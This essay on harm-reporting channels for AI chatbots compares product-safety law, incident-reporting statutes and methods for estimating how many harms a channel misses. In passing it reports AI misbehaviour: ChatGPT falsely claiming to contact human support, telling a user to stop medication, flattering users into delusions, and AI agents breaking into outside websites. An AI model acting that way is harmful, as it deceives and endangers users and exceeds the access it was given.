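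An invented example shows how this affects a company's decisions. Suppose that a chatbot feature is harming people and that removing it would cost the deployer $10 million in lost sales. If the deployer leaves the feature alone, outsiders will prove the harm with probability q, which would cost the deployer $50 million. A deployer that cared only about money would remove the feature if

q × $50 million > $10 million,

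which means only if q is above 20%. If the deployer holds all the evidence and q is 10%, ignoring the harm is cheaper. If an outside body also publishes reports and q rises to 40%, removing the feature is cheaper.

Companies don't usually ignore reports of harm. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and many employees would refuse to ignore reports of injuries. But the temptation to ignore reports is strongest for the harms that are hardest to detect from outside, such as rare, private or delayed ones.

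### The duty to report hazards

American product safety law deals with this conflict by making companies report on themselves. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer goods to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury.

A company must report to CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if nobody has been hurt. If it is truly unsure whether it has to report, it can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. Penalties can be large. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) concerns a company that failed to immediately report a fall hazard with its treadmills.

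A duty that begins when a company obtains information could reward companies that avoid obtaining it. CPSC therefore presumes, after 10 working days, that a company knows everything a reasonable and diligent investigation would have revealed. This discourages companies from dragging out investigations, but it has less effect on companies that never ask their customers anything and so have nothing to investigate.

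Much of what companies report stays secret. Under section 6(b)(5) of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), CPSC generally can't publish a section 15(b) report unless one of these applies:

- it has filed a complaint alleging that the product is a substantial hazard
- it has accepted a settlement dealing with the product
- the company agrees
- it publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure.

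Before CPSC releases other information that identifies a manufacturer, it normally has to give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and the disclosure is fair. The company can go to court to stop the release.

Some secrecy is defensible because companies may report sooner if their reports don't immediately become headlines, and because CPSC concludes that many of the defects they report need no correction.

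Congress wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and it probably doesn't cover a chatbot used through a website. But lawmakers who want AI companies to report harms will face the same choice about secrecy.

### The Rock 'n Play

The Rock 'n Play Sleeper held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. Fisher-Price began selling it for overnight sleep in 2009, although paediatricians advised parents to lay babies flat. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) reports that the company tested it with 62 babies before the launch. By the rule of three, if none of 62 babies dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 21. Fisher-Price went on to sell 4.7 million sleepers and had to rely on reports to discover any rarer danger.

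Regulators in Australia and Canada raised concerns about the sleeper in 2010 and 2011, and in 2012 Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in it. In February 2013 a paediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote to the company that the sleeper was unsafe as a routine sleeping place. Fisher-Price replied nearly three weeks later, after a reminder, that the sleeper met all applicable standards and that worried customers should ask their paediatricians. The company had consulted its lawyers about the reply but nobody with medical training.

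Other warnings reached the marketing department. In research that the company circulated in 2018, 20% of mothers disliked the sleeper, and about half of those said it was unsafe for overnight sleep. A former marketing manager told the committee that his team would normally have passed such concerns to safety staff or engineers, but he couldn't recall whether it had done so in this case.

In February 2018 CPSC asked Fisher-Price for a full report. The company described 14 deaths but denied that they supported any claim that the product had caused or contributed to a death. In one case from two months earlier, according to the incident report, the parents had put their son on his back and fastened the restraints, and found him face down in the morning. A company executive later said the police thought the boy might not have been wearing a restraint.

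Fisher-Price also hired consultants, who calculated that babies were less likely to die in the sleeper than in a crib. CPSC's head of compliance said they had greatly underestimated the number of cribs in use, because families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand. Undercounting cribs makes each one look more dangerous than it is.

CPSC's own count had reached 17 deaths by then. "Holy cow! We need to discuss this," one official wrote to a colleague. In May 2018 the agency warned parents about inclined sleepers in general, but because of section 6(b) it didn't name the Rock 'n Play.

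The secrecy ended by accident in early 2019, when CPSC sent injury data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* without removing the names of products and manufacturers. CPSC asked the magazine to destroy the data, but it refused. Its journalists linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked CPSC for comment on 1 April. Three days later Fisher-Price offered a recall in which existing owners would receive only a new warning label. CPSC insisted on negotiating a refund and announced the recall on 12 April.

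Committee staff concluded that without this mistake, the sleeper might still have been on sale. CPSC's head of compliance gave two other reasons for the agency's sudden urgency: further deaths and early results from a safety study it had commissioned. The staff argue for repealing section 6(b), so their report isn't neutral, but it draws on the company's and the agency's own documents.

Publicity also brought in reports of earlier deaths. CPSC knew of just over 30 deaths when it announced the recall. By January 2023 the total was about 100, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). At least 8 of these babies died after the recall, but most of the others had presumably died before it. If so, CPSC knew of only about a third of the deaths when it acted. Fisher-Price says it couldn't confirm the circumstances of some reported deaths, or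 that the product involved was a Rock 'n Play.

A deployer could repeat Fisher-Price's mistakes if only its lawyers and marketing staff see the warnings. Someone outside sales, marketing and legal should read every serious report and be able to take it directly to the board.

### Deployer, hospital or outside body

Dai and colleagues propose a framework called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts if they show certain patterns. Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism for AI in mainstream use. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news events about many systems. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with one fault at a time.

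A deployer could use the third part of this framework to limit its own conflict of interest. For example, it could announce that three reports of hospital stays after the same update will trigger an outside review. Once three reports came in, its managers would find it harder to decide that three weren't enough.

The administrator can be the deployer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital with an AI scribe), or an outside body (such as a government agency or a charity). The table compares them.

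| Who runs the channel | What it can see | What it can change | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Transcripts, model versions and numbers of users, but little of what happens to people afterwards | The product itself, often within hours | Almost anything that nobody else has a copy of |
| Organisation that uses the product | Its own staff's reports and its own records, but not other customers' experiences | How its staff use the product, and whether it keeps paying for it | Mistakes for which its own patients or customers could sue it |
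| Outside body | Reports about many companies, but no transcripts unless somebody supplies them | Little directly, though it can warn the public, and some regulators can order changes | Less, unless the law keeps it quiet |

A hospital that uses an AI scribe is well placed to notice harm because it can compare what the scribe wrote with what happened to the patient. It can then give its doctors guidance and press the maker for a correction. But most people who talk to a chatbot at home have no organisation to do this for them. Schools and employers that provide chatbots could do it, although an employee may not want to tell her boss about a mental breakdown.

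No single administrator can see everything, which is an argument for having several channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of incident reporting in nine American industries, cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Most drug reactions go unreported, but the number of channels can't explain the whole difference, because a bird hitting an aircraft is much easier to recognise than a side effect.

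Wei and Heim also distinguish between systems meant to help an industry learn and systems meant to hold companies responsible. They found that few systems try to do both, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. People are more likely to volunteer their own mistakes if the body receiving the report won't fine them, but a body that can't punish anyone has little power over a company that ignores the lesson. They suggest setting up separate systems. The aviation agency has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

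For AI products, the same division could mean a confidential channel where engineers at different companies share near misses, and a separate one where the public reports harm to a regulator. The regulator should be able to open an investigation when a user reports an injury, but shouldn't impose fines based on an engineer's account of a near miss.

### Two mixed models

Congress created a partial exception to section 6(b) in 2008, when it ordered CPSC to build the public database that became SaferProducts.gov. Under section 6A of the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC should send a complete report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable, and normally publish it within another ten. The manufacturer can have its comments published alongside the report. If the manufacturer argues that the report is materially inaccurate, CPSC can delay publication for up to five more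 days while it decides whether that is true.

People who report have to give CPSC their contact details and confirm that the report is true as far as they know. CPSC never publishes their names. It can give a name to the manufacturer only with the person's written consent, and the manufacturer can use it only to verify the report.

The restrictions in section 6(b) don't apply to these reports, but they do apply to what companies tell CPSC under section 15(b). A death can therefore become public within about three weeks if a parent reports it, but can remain secret for years if only the company does.

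Section 6A gives the manufacturer a chance to comment but doesn't require it to respond to the person who was hurt. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's long-standing procedure for complaints about banks, the bureau expects the company to respond to the customer within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs longer. The customer can then comment on the response. The bureau also publishes complaints without names, and includes the customer's own account only with consent.

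An AI version could work the same way. The woman who went into hospital with mania would report to the outside body, which would pass her report to the deployer and require an answer by a fixed date. She could let the deployer open her transcripts without showing them to the outside body. The outside body would keep its own copy of the report, so the case would stay on record even if the deployer closed it. The outside body could also look for similar cases at other companies.

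The main risk is the volume of complaints. According to Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose steeply because ordinary people were using AI to write them. If that is right, a deadline for every reply could push companies into sending automatic replies. An outside body would then have to read a sample of the replies as well as check whether they arrived on time.

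### What people told the Federal Trade Commission

Few Americans seem to complain to the FTC about chatbots. The records Gizmodo obtained cover a year and contain 93 complaints about ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some were about fake ChatGPT websites or cancelling subscriptions. In others, people said the chatbot's instructions had made a puppy sick or caused skin burns.

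Several complaints to the FTC described severe psychological harm, and at least two of the people who wrote them wanted a working channel to the deployer, OpenAI. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication. She hadn't contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. A person in Virginia, who had lain awake fearing assassination, wanted a human at OpenAI to respond and asked the company to treat the complaint as "a formal harm report".

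In April 2025, before Allan Brooks's delusion began, a user in Pennsylvania described the same false promise that Brooks received. ChatGPT claimed to be contacting human support every hour about the user's lost work, and the user waited for help while their blood pressure rose. An analyst at OpenAI who had seen the complaint could have tested for the fault early.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a wider set of about 200 complaints, including some about companies such as Anthropic and xAI. Journalists couldn't verify the stories because the FTC had removed the names. Some people had also confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. One person reported uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o. A deployer that heard only from people harmed by using a model would miss harms from removing it.

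The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint. It stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share, and uses them to decide what to investigate. Its spokesperson didn't say whether the agency was using these complaints to investigate any AI company.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The complaints may have had little to do with the investigation, since the companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside websites.

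### What a harmed person can demand

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed such laws. Most of these laws require companies to report certain events to a government but do not give the person who was harmed a right to a response. The table describes the main provisions as passed.

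| Law | Can a harmed person use it? | Who receives the report? | Must anyone answer the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Yes, for illegal content | The service that hosts the content | Yes, with a receipt and a decision, if the person gives contact details |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, the company reports serious incidents | A national authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Yes, if they have grounds to think somebody broke the Act | A national authority | The authority must consider the complaint, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply |
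| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not directly, as developers that sign it report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" | The state's emergency office | No |
| California SB 243 | Yes, by suing the operator of a companion chatbot | A court | Only through the lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act | The reporting duty is on large developers | The state | No |
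| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | The company, or the authorities if it breaks the rules | Yes, the company must report back on the outcome |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Yes, for image-based abuse, serious online abuse and illegal material | The eSafety Commissioner | The commissioner decides whether to act, and can order removal |

The Digital Services Act can help a woman shown in a fabricated image, but it does little for a man who stopped taking his medication on a chatbot's advice, because bad advice in a private chat usually isn't illegal content.

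He would also get little help from the AI Act. Article 73 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. When the article applies, the company normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so a company should check which dates apply to its product.

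The code of practice is voluntary and covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels that exist for reporting incidents, but the code does not require a public channel.

The American laws on frontier models focus on disasters, so developers would not ordinarily have to report one person's psychotic episode. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers in California to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

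SB 243 is closer to everyday harm because it deals with companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a reporting channel, since it takes years and the plaintiff must prove that the company broke the law.

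In Australia, the woman in the image can also complain directly to the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, which can order a service to remove the picture, usually within 24 hours. In the United States, she could use the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

China's rules come closest to giving the man a right to an answer. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must provide an easy way to complain, publish their complaint procedure and how long it takes, and tell people the result. These requirements don't prove that companies give useful answers. The rules also require companies to report illegal content to the government, so a user who complains about a political conversation may be taking a risk.

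### The case for compulsory public reporting

The strongest reason to make deployers report serious harms is that they know far more than anyone else. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that regulators have too little expertise and too little access to companies' systems to judge which risks are real. Compulsory reports would narrow that gap and let regulators compare companies. If five companies reported the same kind of delusion among users of their chatbots, the cause would probably be something the chatbots had in common.

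Publishing reports would also help when a regulator is slow or unable to act, as it did when *Consumer Reports* published information about the Rock 'n Play deaths.

Requiring every company to publish how many harm reports it receives could also protect honest companies. Suppose two chatbots each harm 100 people, but one deployer receives 20 reports and the other receives 2. If only the first publishes its figures, it looks dangerous beside a competitor that publishes nothing. If both have to publish, the first still looks ten times worse, so the law should also require each company to describe its reporting channel and publish the results of independent tests of it.

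#### Cost and noise

Every report takes time to write and read, and a small company may have nobody to spare for the work. The cost to governments also matters. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had received a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone.

They also warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm regulators with poor reports. OpenAI's figures suggest that if the company had to report everyone whose conversations show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, it would send about 70 million reports a year, more than ten times as many as the FDA used to process.

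Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, with voluntary reports for everything else. For a chatbot, the mandatory list might include a death or hospital stay that somebody has linked to the product, and a transcript in which it encouraged suicide. A narrow list would miss harms nobody has anticipated, so the voluntary channel needs its own staff.

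#### Privacy

A compulsory system could give a government very private information. In September 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter objecting to CPSC's plan to collect emergency-room records that include patients' names, birth dates and addresses. The letter points out that the agency's injury surveillance had worked for decades without these details, and that fewer than 1% of cases needed a follow-up investigation that might require identifying someone.

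That history also suggests that the deployer can address the objection by sending the regulator the type of harm, the dates, the model version and the person's approximate age, while withholding the name and transcript. If the regulator needs more, it can ask the deployer to contact the person, who can refuse. The published version should include even less detail, because an unusual account can identify a person even without a name.

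#### Incentives not to look

The hardest objection to answer is that requiring companies to report the harms they know about gives them a reason to avoid learning about them. A deployer could remove its report button, drop its follow-up surveys or delete conversations sooner, and then truthfully say it has nothing to report.

A law could also make large deployers look for harms by requiring each one to run a reporting channel that works without an account. A regulator could test the channel by sending realistic reports, as CCDH did with OpenAI's form, and fine the deployer if they disappeared, however few real reports the deployer had received.

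Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of honest reporting. American companies have to tell the CPSC about certain lawsuits over their products. These reports don't count as admissions that a product is defective, and people suing the company generally can't obtain them. Similar protection for AI harm reports would encourage candour, but might deprive an injured person of evidence. A fair compromise would protect the report that the deployer writes for the regulator, but not the original complaint, the transcript or the record of what the deployer did next. The deployer would then gain nothing in court by leaving a harm out of its report, and could still be held to account for ignoring that harm.

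The remaining reply is to add an outside channel, so that a company can't keep a harm hidden by staying ignorant of it. This works only if the outside body can do its job. CPSC regained enough members to hold formal votes only in September 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The agency says its enforcement results are unprecedented, but Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* quotes former staff who fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever. A law on AI harm reports should therefore set a date by which reports become public automatically, so that publication doesn't depend on whether the regulator has the staff or the courage to release them.

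## Measuring how much harm a channel misses

A deployer will probably receive more harm reports if it improves its reporting channel, but also if its product becomes more dangerous. How to interpret a rise from 100 to 200 reports in a year depends on the capture rate, which is the share of harms that reach the channel (100% minus under-reporting).

| What happened | Harms | Capture rate | Reports |
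|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| The product became more dangerous | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| The channel improved | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| The product became safer and the channel improved a lot | 2,500 | 8% | 200 |

The deployer sees only the last column. To estimate the other two, it needs information about harms that doesn't come from the channel.

### Asking a random sample of users

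Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director, compared a survey with user reports while consulting for Instagram. He emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Instagram's owner, on 5 October 2021 (the email is included in Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, 2023). He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Only 1% of those people reported it, and only 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. By those figures, about 1 in 5,000 people who had a bad experience got the content removed.

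The company had run a detailed survey that summer, from 27 June to 8 July. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides that became a court exhibit, describes a random sample of users, and CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts its size at almost 240,000. Each person answered five questions chosen at random from a list of 22, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" They could answer "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no". People asked only about the past week tend to include older experiences, and the second option lets them report these separately.

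In this survey, 51.6% of people had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. But the 22 issues included too many adverts and app crashes, so this isn't the share of users who were harmed. Bejar's 1% has the same problem, since few people would file a report about adverts. The answers on particular harms are more useful. In the past week, 11.9% of users had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm content. A deployer should calculate a separate capture rate for each kind of harm, because an average over crashes and sexual harassment is a poor measure of either.

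Bejar's email also contained an easy mistake. It said that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that was the share among only the 54.1% who had had some bad experience. The share of the whole age group was about 13% (24.4% of 54.1%), and Bejar used this corrected figure when he testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023).

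Self-reported surveys can mismeasure harm because people misremember, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has called such surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). But outsiders who judge the content can be wrong too. Bejar testified that the content looked harmless to Facebook's staff in half of the experiences teenagers had flagged as most intense.

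Meta's preferred measure, prevalence, is the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. In 2021 an executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%, while 25.3% of the Instagram users surveyed had seen hate in the past week. The platforms and definitions differ, but both figures could be true of the same platform. Someone who sees 1,000 posts in a week, each with an independent 0.05% chance of containing hate speech, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one that does. A deployer that counts only harmful messages, and not the users who see them, can therefore make a widespread problem look negligible.

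A deployer could ask a sample of its users whether the chatbot had hurt them in the past three months and, if so, whether they had told the company. The sample would need to be large. If 50 people describe a harm and one of them reported it, the estimated capture rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11%. To include affected non-users, such as people shown in fabricated images, the deployer would have to survey the general public.

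Even large surveys measure rare harms poorly. In a sample of 240,000 people, a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 would appear two or three times. If 1 respondent in 1,000 misread the question or ticked the wrong box, the survey would also record about 240 false cases.

### Capture-recapture

For rarer harms, the deployer can compare two lists of cases. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many have tags. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

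For harm reports, let n₁ be the number of cases in the channel, n₂ the number in a second source, m the number in both, and N the unknown total. If being in one source makes a case neither more nor less likely to be in the other, the channel's share of the second source should be close to its share of all cases:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a deployer's channel has received reports of 40 people who were hospitalized after a chatbot encouraged a delusion. A survey of clinics finds 50 such patients, 5 of whom were also reported through the channel. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 5 = 400, so the channel captured an estimated 10% of cases. The two sources together contain 85 different people, which leaves an estimated 315 in neither.

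This estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only five people. The 95% range for the capture rate runs from about 3% to 22%, which puts the total between about 180 and 1,200. Matching mistakes can also change the estimate a lot. If one of the five had reported anonymously and nobody had recognised her, the overlap would fall to four and the estimate would rise to 500.

#### When the sources are not independent

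A larger problem is that the two sources may be connected. If the overlap is k times what it would be for independent sources, the formula gives N/k instead of N.

Suppose there are 800 cases, of which the reporting channel records 40 and clinics record 50. If the two sources are independent, they will have an average overlap of 2.5 cases. If some clinics tell their patients about the channel and this doubles the overlap to 5, the estimated total is 400, half the true number, and the channel appears to capture 10% of cases when it captures only 5%. If instead people who get good care at a clinic feel no need to write to the company, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

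The sources can be connected even if nobody tells anybody anything, because severe cases are more likely to appear in both. Suppose there are 400 cases, half severe and half mild:

| | Cases | Chance of being in the channel | Chance of being in the clinic survey | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 18% | 23% | 8.28 |
| Mild | 200 | 2% | 2% | 0.08 |

The channel still has 40 cases and the clinics 50, but the overlap is about 8.4 cases. The formula then gives about 240 cases instead of 400. Estimating the severe and mild cases separately would remove this error in principle, but there would probably be no mild case in both sources, so the formula could not estimate the mild cases.

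Most of the likely connections between a clinic survey and a reporting channel inflate the channel's estimated capture rate, so the estimate is probably too high. The method also can't count people who would never appear in either source, such as a man who hides his delusion from everyone.

The second source should find cases differently from the channel. Two public databases of AI incidents would make a poor pair, because both draw heavily on news stories. They can also count different things. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for chatbot-related self-harm in 2025 and found 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database and 77 in a filtered set from the OECD's monitor. Of the 12, only six were about individual people. Three were safety tests, and three covered whole groups, including one based on OpenAI's own figures for suicidal users.

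Clinics can't simply hand over patients' names for matching, but they can ask each patient, "Did you or anyone else report this to the company?" If 5 of 50 say yes, the deployer gets a 10% reporting rate without learning who the patients are. The question should name the company, because many patients who say they reported a side effect mean that they told their doctor.

### Sending test reports

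None of this shows what happens to a report after it arrives. To find out, an outside tester can send invented but realistic reports and record whether and when the company replies and corrects the fault. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Bejar, speaking to senators, suggested a similar test that involved finding an account that seems to be selling images of child abuse, reporting it and seeing what the company does.

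CCDH's 20 reports to OpenAI were a small test of this kind. A larger test would give a usable estimate. If a tester sends 100 varied reports and the company handles 80 of them properly, the true share of such reports it handles properly is probably between 71% and 87%.

Test reports can also reveal unequal treatment, because the tester can change one detail and keep everything else the same. For example, the tester can submit the same story in English and in Spanish, or as a user and as a user's mother. If the channel properly handles 80% of reports in one language and 60% in the other, the tester needs about 80 reports in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

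The tester should give an independent person a list of the test reports in advance, so that the deployer can remove them from its statistics afterwards. The reports shouldn't describe someone in immediate danger, since staff might neglect a real emergency or send the police to a stranger's home. Test reports also can't show whether real people would find the form, because the tester already knows where it is.

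The deployer can also check its own decisions by having different staff review a random sample of closed reports. Meta seems to have had figures on how often it mishandled reports. In a lawsuit, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) cites an internal document from 2023 estimating that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them. Meta allegedly ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

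### Looking for harm in conversation logs

Deployers can look for signs of harm in conversations whether or not anyone reports it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
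|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The numbers also include people who would be unwell even without ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't calculate a capture rate by dividing its harm reports by these numbers.

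The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 in 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5 in 10,000 of the other users will flag about 7 in 10,000, and only about a quarter of those will be real cases. Even clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were acceptable.

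OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. A deployer can measure the effect of such a change by scoring the same sample of old conversations with both the old and new methods. Otherwise, a fall in the published rate might only reflect a narrower definition.

### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Outsiders can't see the logs, but they can read what users post in public. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to sort the posts into themes, then checked whether the themes became more or less common around major releases. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for therapy or emotional support both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

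The researchers also tested whether anyone could have noticed this at the time. Their monitoring method compares how common a theme is now with how common it was in the past, and raises an alert when it has grown by more than 5%. Like the betting test on vaccine reports, it limits the chance of a false alert, here to 10%. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts by 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made GPT-4o's behaviour a public issue.

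This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which theme would matter. The result also depended on how well the software could recognise that theme. When it was trained only on posts up to March 2023, it never raised an alert.

More posts about therapy also don't necessarily mean more harm. About 20% of these posts described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of posts overall. With the alert, OpenAI would have known in October 2024 that a sensitive use was growing and that it should ask those users how they were doing.

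Public posts can show how strongly people feel about something that looks minor in the logs. OpenAI contributed to a report on ChatGPT usage, which found that only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change (30%) involved emotional support or attachment. People who post are not typical users, since Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and upset people have more reason to post. Even so, the posts showed OpenAI a strength of feeling that a count of messages doesn't measure.

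A deployer can also compare the mix of problems in public posts with the mix in its own channel. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 social media posts about AI harms and placed 82,024 of them, about 14%, under psychological distress and emotional harm. If only 1% of a chatbot company's reports were about distress, its form might be discouraging people from reporting it. The comparison is crude, because people post and report for different reasons.

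### Could monitoring replace user reports?

Automated monitoring has big advantages over reports. It covers people who are ashamed, don't know where to report or don't realise that anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found many troubling conversations that users had rated highly, and few of those users would have filed a report. Monitoring is also fast, and it doesn't favour educated people the way reporting seems to.

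Anthropic's system Clio groups Claude conversations by similarity and labels the groups, so it can reveal uses nobody was looking for. But Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all chats is quite different from a collection of problems that people chose to report. For instance, Clio might show that many users discuss their medicines, but not which of them became ill.

| Person harmed | What the logs can show | Who might report it |
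|---|---|---|
| A man delighted by a false discovery | The chatbot encouraging him | A relative, or he himself after he recovers |
| A man who stopped taking his medication | The advice, but seldom the illness | He, his wife or his doctor |
| A woman in a fabricated image | The instruction that produced the image, but not who has seen it | She, if she learns of the image |
| A man who slowly lost touch with his friends | His hours of use | Probably nobody, unless the deployer asks |

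Monitoring and reports therefore miss different cases, so staff can use each to check the other. Suppose 200 people send harm reports with their conversations attached, and the monitoring system had already flagged 120 of those conversations. The system catches about 60% of the harms people report, and staff can study the other 80 conversations to find out why the system missed them. When a report reveals a new kind of harm, they can search for similar conversations and estimate how many other people it affects. Bejar told the senators that algorithms are only as good as their inputs, and reports are one of the few inputs that come from the person who was hurt.

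Scanning also reduces users' privacy. To find 7 people in 10,000, the deployer has to examine the conversations of the other 9,993, many of whom have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Some already worry about this. On r/ChatGPT, posts about therapy were about twice as likely as other posts to mention privacy. If people stop confiding in a monitored chatbot, or move to a model that runs on their own computer, scanning can no longer detect harm to them.

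A deployer that only wants to measure harm can scan far fewer users. If 0.07% of users show a particular sign, a random sample of a million would include about 700 of them. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% of its true value, leaving aside the system's own mistakes, so OpenAI wouldn't have to scan the other 799 million users. It would have to scan everyone to help each person in danger, and that needs a separate justification, including evidence that its help works.

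Monitoring makes reports unnecessary only for harms that are visible in a conversation and that the system already recognises.

### What a deployer should publish

A deployer could publish a few figures once or twice a year and let outsiders judge its channel by them.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate for each kind of harm, with a range | Surveys for common harms, capture-recapture for rarer ones | Connected sources usually make it too high |
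| Time from harm to report | Dates on the form | Recent harms always seem to be reported quickly |
| Time from report to action | Case records and test reports | Leaving out open cases hides the slowest ones |
| Share of reporters who got a specific answer | Case records and test reports | Automatic acknowledgements can inflate it |
| Differences in all of these by language, country and type of reporter | The same sources | Small groups give unstable figures |

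A deployer should wait a year before publishing the delay between harm and report for any month. In January, it can't yet have received a report that arrives six months after a harm in December, so December's delays will seem short. The time from report to action should include reports that are still open. If a deployer resolves 60 of 100 reports within a week and never acts on the other 40, the average for resolved reports is under a week, which looks excellent. It would be fairer to say that 60% of people saw action within a week and 40% were still waiting at the end of the year.

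A reply may not help the person who reported the harm, so the deployer should also ask them whether it did. According to Bejar's testimony, Facebook had learned by 2015 that the best test of its support tools was to ask, "Did you get help with what you needed?" After his team redesigned the tool that teenagers used to report bullying and other problems, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, even though the final version had more steps.

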